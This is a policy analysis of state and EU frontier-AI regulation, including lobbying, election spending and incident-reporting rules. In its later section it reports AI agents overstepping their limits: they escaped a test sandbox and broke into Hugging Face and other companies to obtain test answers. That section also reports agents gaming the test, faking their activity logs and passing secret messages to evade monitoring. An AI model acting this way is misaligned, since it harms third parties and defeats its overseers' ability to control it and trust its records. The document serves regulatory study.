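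The regulatory-threat hypothesis fits the timing of this reversal but does not explain it well. Anthropic made the promise when federal regulation looked likely and dropped it after Washington retreated, and no surviving law required it. Anthropic itself mentioned that federal policy had shifted toward competitiveness. But under the hypothesis, companies restrain themselves to avoid regulation, and Anthropic had supported SB 53. A better explanation is that it had hoped its example would lead to rules binding everyone, and saw less point in restraint once such rules looked unlikely.

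Anthropic's later conduct fits that explanation. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* refers to a call by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for developers to coordinate on the pace of frontier AI. Anthropic also appears to have voluntarily postponed a large training run to January 2027, according to a commenter in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

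### Models below the threshold

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, gave data on how Anthropic's models had improved since 2023. The article mainly concerned a proposal to pace AI development by how well models predict text. The more important disclosure for SB 53 was that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations in training, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reported. Many of these models had used considerably less, and some had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

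The statute counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on a base model and 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 9.5 × 10^25, just under the 10^26 threshold. A later upgrade using another 10^25 would raise the total to 1.05 × 10^26, so the upgraded model would be covered. But this way of counting does not obviously solve the problem with the threshold, because Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the company's figure already included reinforcement learning, according to backslashN.

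The statute does not mention the computing used to train a separate, larger model whose outputs then help train a smaller one. A developer might therefore train one large model above the statute's computing threshold and use its outputs to help train several capable smaller models that stay below it.

Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough. A commenter in the same thread guessed that the Mythos and Fable models had exceeded it, while several versions of Claude Opus had not. Most of the duties, including the framework, model reports, internal-use summaries and mandatory incident reports, apply only to models above the threshold. The whistleblower rules also cover catastrophic risks from a frontier developer's smaller models.

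Claude Opus 4.6 offers a small test of the law's influence. Anthropic published a detailed system card with the model in February 2026, though the commenter estimates that the model was probably below SB 53's threshold. If so, SB 53 did not require the card, which suggests that California's law was not the reason Anthropic published it. The EU's AI Act may well have applied, since its threshold is ten times lower, so legal pressure could still have played a part.

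The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave lawmakers some warning in October, noting that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations and that more efficient training could put riskier models below that threshold. One of the law's main supporters turned out to have trained leading models below it, though most people had expected the problem to come from small companies or Chinese developers. The trade groups that had objected to judging developers by size were right that size was a poor measure of risk, although they had small companies in mind.

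According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said Anthropic had regarded the 10^26 threshold as a starting point when it backed SB 53, and had recommended lowering it to 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. Asking for more regulatory exposure fits poorly with the theory that companies try to reduce it. The added burden on Anthropic would be modest, though, since it already publishes most of what the law would require.

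David Sacks, an investor Trump had appointed as his AI adviser, objected in October to a federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his argument that a threshold of 10^25 would eventually cover much smaller companies. SB 53's $500 million revenue test would exempt most start-ups from its heavier duties. His concern is stronger for a law without such a test, or for companies that grow quickly.

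California cannot easily adjust the threshold. The earlier bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the September amendments removed that power. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, and the legislature has to pass them. The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify which models are covered. At present they usually can't, because developers keep their training compute totals secret. Even in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the public could not confirm that the model was large enough for SB 53 to apply.

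## New York's RAISE Act before it takes effect

By 2026 SB 53 was in force, but companies could still influence New York's RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. Companies therefore had about nine months in which the terms could change, then another nine to prepare to comply. They could respond by improving their safety work, getting the law weakened, or both.

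### How the terms changed after the vote

A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that lawmakers later pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless the text of California's SB 53 replaced it entirely, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, compromised on a version that took much of its text from that law. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments three months later.

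Bores's first draft required annual outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but lawmakers cut both provisions before the June vote. His office said New York labor law already covered most of what the whistleblower section did.

The table compares the June bill with the final law. The details on test records, incidents, spending on computing and the original start date come from an earlier print of the bill that the New York State Senate published.

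| Subject | Bill of June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some distilled models | Above 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for such models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Risky releases | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
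| Tests | Records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them | Published summaries of risk assessments and results |
| Severe harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Reportable incidents | Evidence of increased risk is enough | Most categories require actual harm |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
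| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The most important provision lost from the June bill was its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The attorney general could have sued a company for such a release even if the company's own framework permitted it. The final law instead follows California in requiring a company to assess the risk, publish a summary and keep to its own rules.

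In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul reasonably objected that the original version would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". A company could not have known which risks a court would consider unreasonable. But that uncertainty would also have given companies a reason to test thoroughly and leave a margin of safety. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact. That is a fair description of the publication requirements, but the article's list of changes omits the release ban.

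The new revenue test makes little difference to Google or OpenAI. It matters more for a start-up that spends, say, $300 million on training and earns $50 million a year. The June bill would have imposed its full duties on that company. Under the final law, it must publish basic facts about its models and report incidents, but the attorney general's fines are aimed at large developers (Davis Polk, 2026).

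Dropping distilled models from the RAISE Act now looks like a mistake. Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that it gains similar abilities. The June bill covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the smaller model's computing cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations, which shows how much a computing threshold can miss. Outsiders do not know whether Anthropic distilled any of those models from a larger one. If it did, the June bill could have covered them, but the final laws in New York and California do not.

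The final law cut the maximum fines by 90%. Three violations could cost a company up to $7 million, compared with $70 million under the June bill and $3 million in California. Companies also benefited from the later start date. Had Hochul signed the bill unchanged in December, it would have taken effect 90 days later, on 19 March 2026. The delay gave Congress more than nine extra months to override the law before anyone had to comply.

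It is hard to tell how much of this the industry achieved. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political group funded largely by technology investors and executives, opposed the original bill but accepted the amended one. The group launched with about $100 million in August 2025, while Hochul was still deciding, so New York politicians had reason to think that supporting a strict law could draw spending against them. Outside the group, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X in June 2025 that the bill seemed too broad and could put smaller companies at risk.

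But Hochul also had California's law as a model, and eight days before she signed the RAISE Act, Trump had ordered officials to challenge state AI laws. She could have reached the same compromise even with much less lobbying.

### What New York kept

New York will have a specialist regulator, which California lacks. The final law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI.

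A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with this office. The statement must give the company's business names, addresses, contacts and main owners, and the company must renew it every two years. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders will know which developers accept that the law covers them, but not which of their models it covers.

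Developers must also pay a proportionate share of the office's running costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue. But the attorney general can seek much larger fines for missing documents, and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) counts the disclosure statement as one of those documents.

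The office's power to write regulations could matter more than registration. The office can add reporting and publication requirements, so developers can't assume that the March 2026 text contains everything the law will require. In California, by contrast, the legislature must vote even to update the computing threshold. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports Hochul saying in September that the state could also investigate safeguards such as a "kill switch" for shutting down a model. The examples in the statute concern information, so a rule requiring a kill switch might exceed the office's powers, and Hochul might need new legislation.

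New York also kept Bores's 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, which is much shorter than California's. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and MultiState thinks this limit could help it survive a claim that the state is interfering with interstate commerce. New York protects whistleblowers less than California does, since the RAISE Act has no protections of its own for them.

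New York has broader legal powers than California but so far few people to use them. Its regulator, now called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), got its first full-time employee in September 2026, when Hochul named the compliance lawyer Marc Gilman as deputy director. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later the attorney general, Letitia James, announced the unit that will enforce the law, but she was still hiring its staff, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

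### Illinois brings back audits

Illinois went further than either state. Its SB 315 takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026) and will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require such audits.

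Illinois adopted its audit requirement after lawmakers in California and New York had both removed audits from their bills. The requirement addresses the main weakness of SB 53, that nobody routinely checks whether companies do what they say. An auditor working for Illinois would probably examine much the same framework that the company publishes in California and New York, so a bad finding could cause the company trouble in all three states.

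In the p × C model, Illinois raised both the chance that a developer would face a strict state law somewhere and the cost of that law. Weakening one state's bill gives a company little protection if the next state can restore the provisions that were removed. That helps explain why opponents of state regulation wanted Congress to preempt it, and why they spent so heavily on congressional elections.

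### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores ran for Congress in 2026 in New York's 12th District, which covers much of Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary on 23 June, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Stan also reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the group $25 million each, and that its other major donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

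Leading the Future announced the campaign in November 2025, when Hochul could still veto or weaken the RAISE Act, so it may have been partly meant to influence her decision. But the group was still spending in June 2026, almost three months after Hochul had signed the final terms, when defeating Bores could no longer change them. The campaign's total spending was also eight times the maximum fine for a first violation. The later spending makes more sense as an attempt to make future laws less likely by keeping Bores out of Congress and warning other politicians. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups backed by OpenAI's leadership and Andreessen's firm wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them. Leading the Future described its position more mildly, saying it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead.

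A pooled fund also matters less to companies tempted to leave such work to their rivals, because a few rich donors can fund it for the whole industry.

Leading the Future's spending against Bores drew even more money to his side. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic that favors stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting him. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* gives a wider count of pro-Bores spending, $19.26 million, which is more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor who pledged about $3.5 million, said he got involved because of what he called OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates who wanted regulation.

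Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39.1%. The result was a poor test of whether voters would punish a politician for regulating AI, because Lasher, a fellow assemblyman, had also supported the RAISE Act. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, had said before the vote that his side would "win either way". In his victory speech, quoted in Fortune (2026), Lasher told the two AI companies that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) doubted that the outcome would scare future candidates away from AI safety. Bores's campaign had shown that a candidate attacked by the industry could attract a lot of money.

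The political groups became more cautious afterward. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that the two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it on Bores alone. Only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end. The candidate it spent the most on in a competitive race, a Republican running for Senate in South Carolina, lost despite its $4.8 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. State legislators writing AI bills in 2027 will probably fear such a campaign less than Hochul and Bores would have in 2025.

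### Spending by Meta and Anthropic

In September 2025 Meta used company money to launch a group supporting technology-friendly candidates for state office, and its budget for the 2026 elections reached $65 million. Anastasakos (2026), in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, reports that Meta had taken back $25 million of that by 17 October 2026, leaving $40 million.

In California, Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20% of contributions to outside groups active in the state's legislative races. Johnson and Kimelman (2026) report in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* that the industry spent tens of millions of dollars on races that could affect rules for both AI and data centers. Meta also has a large stake in social media laws, so only part of this money was a response to frontier safety rules like SB 53.

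Meta shows that a company can do more visible safety work while fighting regulation. In the year it prepared to spend $65 million on elections, it also published a stricter set of tests and its first full risk reports on flagship models. OpenAI also kept publishing safety reports while its president, Greg Brockman, funded opposition to state laws, but it is a weaker example because the money came from him and investors rather than the company. A company that expects to lose some political fights has good reason to prepare for compliance while it lobbies.

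Anthropic funded the other side. It gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to the network, and announced another $20 million on 22 July, Reuters reported in *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Sledge says Anthropic barred the use of its donations in elections. That condition weakens the link between Anthropic and the Bores race, but a donation that pays for a nonprofit's lobbying can free other donors' money for campaigns. Carson denied that his network was merely Anthropic's tool, saying it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before the company contributed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to a Public First super PAC, which can spend on elections (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

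The hypothesis doesn't easily explain why a company would pay to increase the regulatory threat to itself. One possible explanation is that C differs between companies. Anthropic already publishes most of what these laws require, so a new law would cost it less than a rival that publishes less, and might give it an advantage. Leading the Future made a cruder version of this argument when it accused Anthropic of trying to buy Bores a seat. Sincere concern about AI risk would also explain the donations, and they can't show which motive was stronger. Either way, Anthropic's safety work came before its support for regulation, which is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts.

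### Preparing for January 2027

It is hard to identify any safety measure that a company adopted in 2026 because of the RAISE Act, most likely because the amendments left developers little new to do. A framework written for SB 53 should satisfy most of New York's requirements, and Davis Polk advised developers to reuse their California compliance work. Davis Wright Tremaine suggested that large developers consider asking DIGIT for permission to send their summaries of internal-use risks less often than every three months, which would reduce paperwork but not make any model safer.

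Faster incident reporting is the main exception. To meet New York's deadline, a developer must notice quickly when someone has stolen a model's weights or a model has evaded its controls, and tell reportable incidents from ordinary bugs. Davis Wright Tremaine advised companies to build systems for this before January. Some may well have done so without announcing it, so the lack of announcements is only weak evidence that they did nothing. If a developer improved its incident response in the second half of 2026, New York's law would be one of several possible causes, because European fines, federal pressure and a series of escaped AI agents also gave companies reasons to act that summer.

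## The Hugging Face attack under European and state law

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when AI agents built on two of them left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for the answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack another company. According to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models Gone Rogue*, Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and disclosed that Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests.

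European and Californian law both applied to OpenAI at the time of the attack. This allows a nearly controlled comparison of the two laws, because the company and the event were the same and only the duties differed.

### What each law requires companies to report

| Law | Recipient | What companies must report | Deadline | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | AI Office | Serious incidents | Without undue delay. The Code allows 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | In force, but no fines until 2 August |
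| SB 53 | Cal OES | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| RAISE Act | DIGIT | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Not in force until 1 January 2027 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the European deadlines, and *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives California's. The Code's deadlines run from when a company learns that its model was involved.

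Illinois's SB 315 defines a critical safety incident exactly as California and New York do, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The shared definition has four categories:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that causes death or bodily injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophe above the laws' threshold for deaths, injuries or damage
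- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

New York's reporting deadline is one-fifth as long as California's, but the shorter deadline would have made no difference in an attack like this one because it applies only to critical safety incidents.

### Applying the state definition

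Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small, so the attack does not fall into any of the first three categories. To fall into the fourth, it had to meet three conditions.

The first condition is deception. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but they could not tell from public reports whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence became stronger in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is a fairly clear case of deception.

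The second condition excludes only evaluations designed to bring out the deceptive behavior. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* read the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably met this condition.

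The third condition is the hardest to apply because the law gives no measure of a "material" increase in risk. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that nearly every improvement in a model's abilities increases risk somewhat, and that a break-in with limited damage falls far short of mass death. But METR found that about 700 agents had joined an attack that no human ordered, which is more alarming than a high score on a hacking test. A company could therefore defend either answer.

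Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. His reading was reasonable, but he gave it more than two weeks before METR's report. Outsiders also can't confirm that both models exceeded SB 53's computing threshold. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

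The definition has a practical flaw under either reading. A company must report only if it already knows that its model was deceptive and that the risk had increased, although reports are meant to help officials find such things out. Lawmakers had removed broader categories from SB 53 before passing it. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right, but the narrower law did leave California without a clear right to a report.

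Officials might have learned little even from a mandatory report. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require not much more than the date and a short summary. Officials would still not have known how secure the test environment was or whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings.

### Applying the European rules

The Code fits the facts better than the state definition because it has a deadline specifically for cybersecurity breaches and does not require anyone to be hurt. But the AI Act may not have applied.

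Küsters concluded in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably fell outside the EU AI Act's reporting duty. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55 concerns models already on it. The test was internal, and one of the two models, which OpenAI said was chiefly responsible, was unreleased.

But the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, as Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* pointed out, so its provider had to report serious incidents involving it. Herbosch (2026) also argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

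The argument for a duty to report seems stronger because Sol took part in the attack, but OpenAI's test only happened to include a released model. If OpenAI had run the same evaluation with only unreleased models, the argument would have been much weaker, although Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in.

### Who told Brussels, and when

Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that an agent had compromised another company's systems and "we learned of it from a corporate blog", as quoted in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Yet OpenAI had reported the attack to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The dates suggest that both accounts are right:

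- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had attacked it, without naming the developer.
- By 21 July: OpenAI told the European Commission privately.
- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed publicly that its models were responsible.
- 28 July: The Next Web published Benifei's complaint.
- 30 July: Anthropic disclosed its three breaches, having also told the Commission first.
- 31 July: Commission officials revealed that both companies had contacted them before going public.

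*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reports the officials' statement. Benifei is a member of parliament, not of the Commission, and the AI Office had not announced OpenAI's notice, so he probably did learn of the attack from the blog post, as the public did. His complaint was a fair criticism of how little the Commission shared, but it doesn't show that OpenAI failed to tell the regulator about the attack. Tech Policy Press reported on 30 July that a group representing small technology companies had likewise complained that Europe's response was "silence".

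Whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline depends on when it learned that its agents were responsible. OpenAI has said it found out only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. A notice sent before the announcement on 21 July was on time if OpenAI found out on or after 16 July, but may have been late if it found out a few days earlier.

OpenAI notified the Commission less than two weeks before fines became possible, although a lawyer could have disputed its duty to do so. This fits the regulatory-threat hypothesis quite well, because a private notice took little effort and withholding one could have hurt OpenAI's standing with a regulator that would soon be able to fine it. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public and was investigating, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep its role secret for long.

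Two less visible incidents offer a better test of what OpenAI would report unprompted:

- **RubyGems.** Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI agents had targeted this software registry in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.
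- **The German wiki.** OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language website for two months and posted about 18,000 messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this too. Euractiv says OpenAI did not report it. The Next Web, citing Reuters, says the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when.

The accounts of the wiki conflict, and the public record does not show which is right. The Next Web cites a named official for its version, but Euractiv published its contrary account on 18 September, when the question was already well known. The missing date matters because OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before they confirmed the incident on 5 September.

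OpenAI thus clearly reported the attack that its victim had already announced, but did not formally report at least one that the public did not yet know about. Euractiv suggested the company might be reading "serious incident" narrowly. OpenAI could defend that reading, because the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be and neither case caused measurable harm. Still, the pattern fits a company that reports when it thinks it has to, or when the news will come out anyway.

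### The AI Office's questions

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over some documents when the AI Office first asked, but the office judged them insufficient and used its formal powers to send both companies requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said in October that the office's security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

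The two companies had formal requests by mid-October, but it is less certain when they received them. Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) says requests about containment reportedly went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the end of August. That is hard to reconcile with Virkkunen's earlier statement that some leading developers had received no safety questions.

In November, the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents had happened, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor. Asking for a fact as basic as the number of incidents suggests that the voluntary notices had given the Commission an incomplete picture.

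The Commission can fine a company for supplying incomplete information in response to these requests, but by late November they had not led to a fine or an order to change a model. The Next Web reported in July that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

### Does the AI Act reach unreleased models?

The companies' strongest legal defense in Europe is the testing exemption. But the Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including tests like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market. It planned to decide case by case.

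Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He wanted the Commission to explain quickly how it interpreted the exemption, and said the Act would need updating if a broad interpretation was right. A company deciding whether to report an escape within five days can't wait for the Commission to work out whether the Act applies.

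Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the exemption cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. The text gives this view some support, because the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's live systems, although OpenAI did not intend to test them there. The counterargument is that "testing in real-world conditions" normally describes a planned trial, not an accident. A court could accept either reading.

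The AI Act lets the Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, although Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer in Ireland, told MLex that the AI Office's tools were too weak and that it could not keep models off the European market. Withdrawal does not help when the model was never on sale, so Scannell is nearly right that fines are the strongest tool for incidents during testing.

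The uncertainty reduces the regulatory threat during testing, when the danger may be greatest. Companies often test their strongest models with fewer safeguards to see what the models can do. If the Act applies only after release, a developer faces less legal pressure to secure these tests than to document the finished product.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

SB 53 had not required a report, but California still had other laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November the state filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company.

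The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, neither of which was written for AI. The unfair-competition claim lets the state argue that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight. The nuisance claim is that OpenAI's testing is a continuing danger that a court should order the company to remedy.

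The state says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that in the preceding weeks the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies.

The state alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure needs some caution because it is the state's summary of what OpenAI told it, and a loss of control could mean anything from an agent visiting a forbidden website to an attack on another company. Still, it is far more than the handful of incidents that the press had reported by then.

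The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

In July, OpenAI called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said it needed to strengthen its models' alignment, its protections during evaluations and its monitoring of internal tests. It later said that better safeguards had taken substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. A spokesperson also said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities.

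OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for years, and by its own account it had detected irregular activity in May. This history supports the state's argument that the attack was foreseeable, even if it was unprecedented. But it doesn't settle whether OpenAI's precautions were unreasonable by the standards of the time, particularly since Anthropic and Meta also had breakouts.

The suit changes the estimate of legal risk in California. SB 53's fines are limited to $1 million per violation and depend on narrow definitions. The unfair-competition law allows only $2,500 per violation, but a court may count many violations. If it counted one violation for each of 10,000 misled customers, the penalty could reach $25 million. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company much more by delaying new products.

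California's general laws were in force well before January 2025, and the federal retreat did not change them. Even a developer that cared only about legal costs therefore always had some reason to prevent its models from attacking other companies. This makes the regulatory-threat hypothesis harder to test, because a company with no exposure to SB 53 could still lose a great deal in a California court.

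### Which disclosures the law required

| Disclosure | Recipient | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's notice of the Hugging Face attack | European Commission | Probably, but lawyers disagree |
| Anthropic's notice of its three breaches | European Commission | Disputed, for the same reasons |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's public statements | Public | No |
| METR and Redwood Research's investigation | Public | No |
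| Answers to the AI Office's formal requests | AI Office | Yes |
| Answers to California's subpoenas | Attorney general | Yes |

Nearly everything the public knows in detail about the attack came from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI described it in a blog post, its staff explained it at a security conference in August, and it let outside researchers investigate. This openness was more than public relations, because the researchers found things that embarrassed the company.

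But OpenAI also decided what the researchers could examine. They looked at 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that they agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. A regulator or a court would most want answers to those questions.

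California used ordinary investigative powers to compel some of the information that voluntary disclosure had left out, after its specialist AI law had produced nothing. The figure of more than 80 losses of control came from OpenAI's dealings with the attorney general, and the public learned of it only because the state sued. EU regulators may know as much or more, but their information is confidential.

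Voluntary disclosure also puts the first company to disclose at a disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies offering information will face more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. OpenAI's experience supports them, since it published its account in July and California sued it in November. A rival that saw this might disclose less next time. A reporting duty that applied to everyone would remove much of that disadvantage.

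### OpenAI's changing position on state law

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. On 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, its chief global affairs officer wrote to Governor Newsom. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), recommended that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

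According to the letter, the Code already imposed similar requirements, and federal experts could carry out tests a state could not. The events of 2026 partly support this, since European rules gave OpenAI a reason to notify a regulator of the attack and SB 53 arguably did not. But under the proposal, California would have relied on either a Code that a company can leave at any time or a voluntary federal agreement, with less power of its own to enforce either.

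OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. It then backed the laws in New York and Illinois, which The Next Web describes as stronger. By 15 July 2026, OpenAI was calling this approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that gradually become a national standard. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) endorsed published safety frameworks, incident reporting and independent audits. He also warned against "mission creep" and said states should not manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews.

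Hugging Face disclosed the attack the next day. On 31 July, ten days after admitting its role in the attack, OpenAI described its compliance with European law in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026). The article has a section on cybersecurity and lists incident response among the subjects OpenAI's safety frameworks cover, but it does not mention the attack.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by covering frontier models during training and evaluation, and by requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents and improve cybersecurity throughout development. These changes would address what went wrong in July. Lehane had written an article five weeks earlier asking states to keep to a few core elements, and the changes go further than that.

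Most of the reversal came before the attack, however. Between August 2025 and mid-July 2026, OpenAI moved from asking California to defer to other regimes to supporting state laws with audits. The attack can explain why OpenAI asked for rules on models in training, but not why it had already accepted state regulation. It more likely did so because Congress and the White House had failed to stop the states, which made similar state laws the next best outcome for a company that wanted a single standard.

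### Why ask for a stronger law?

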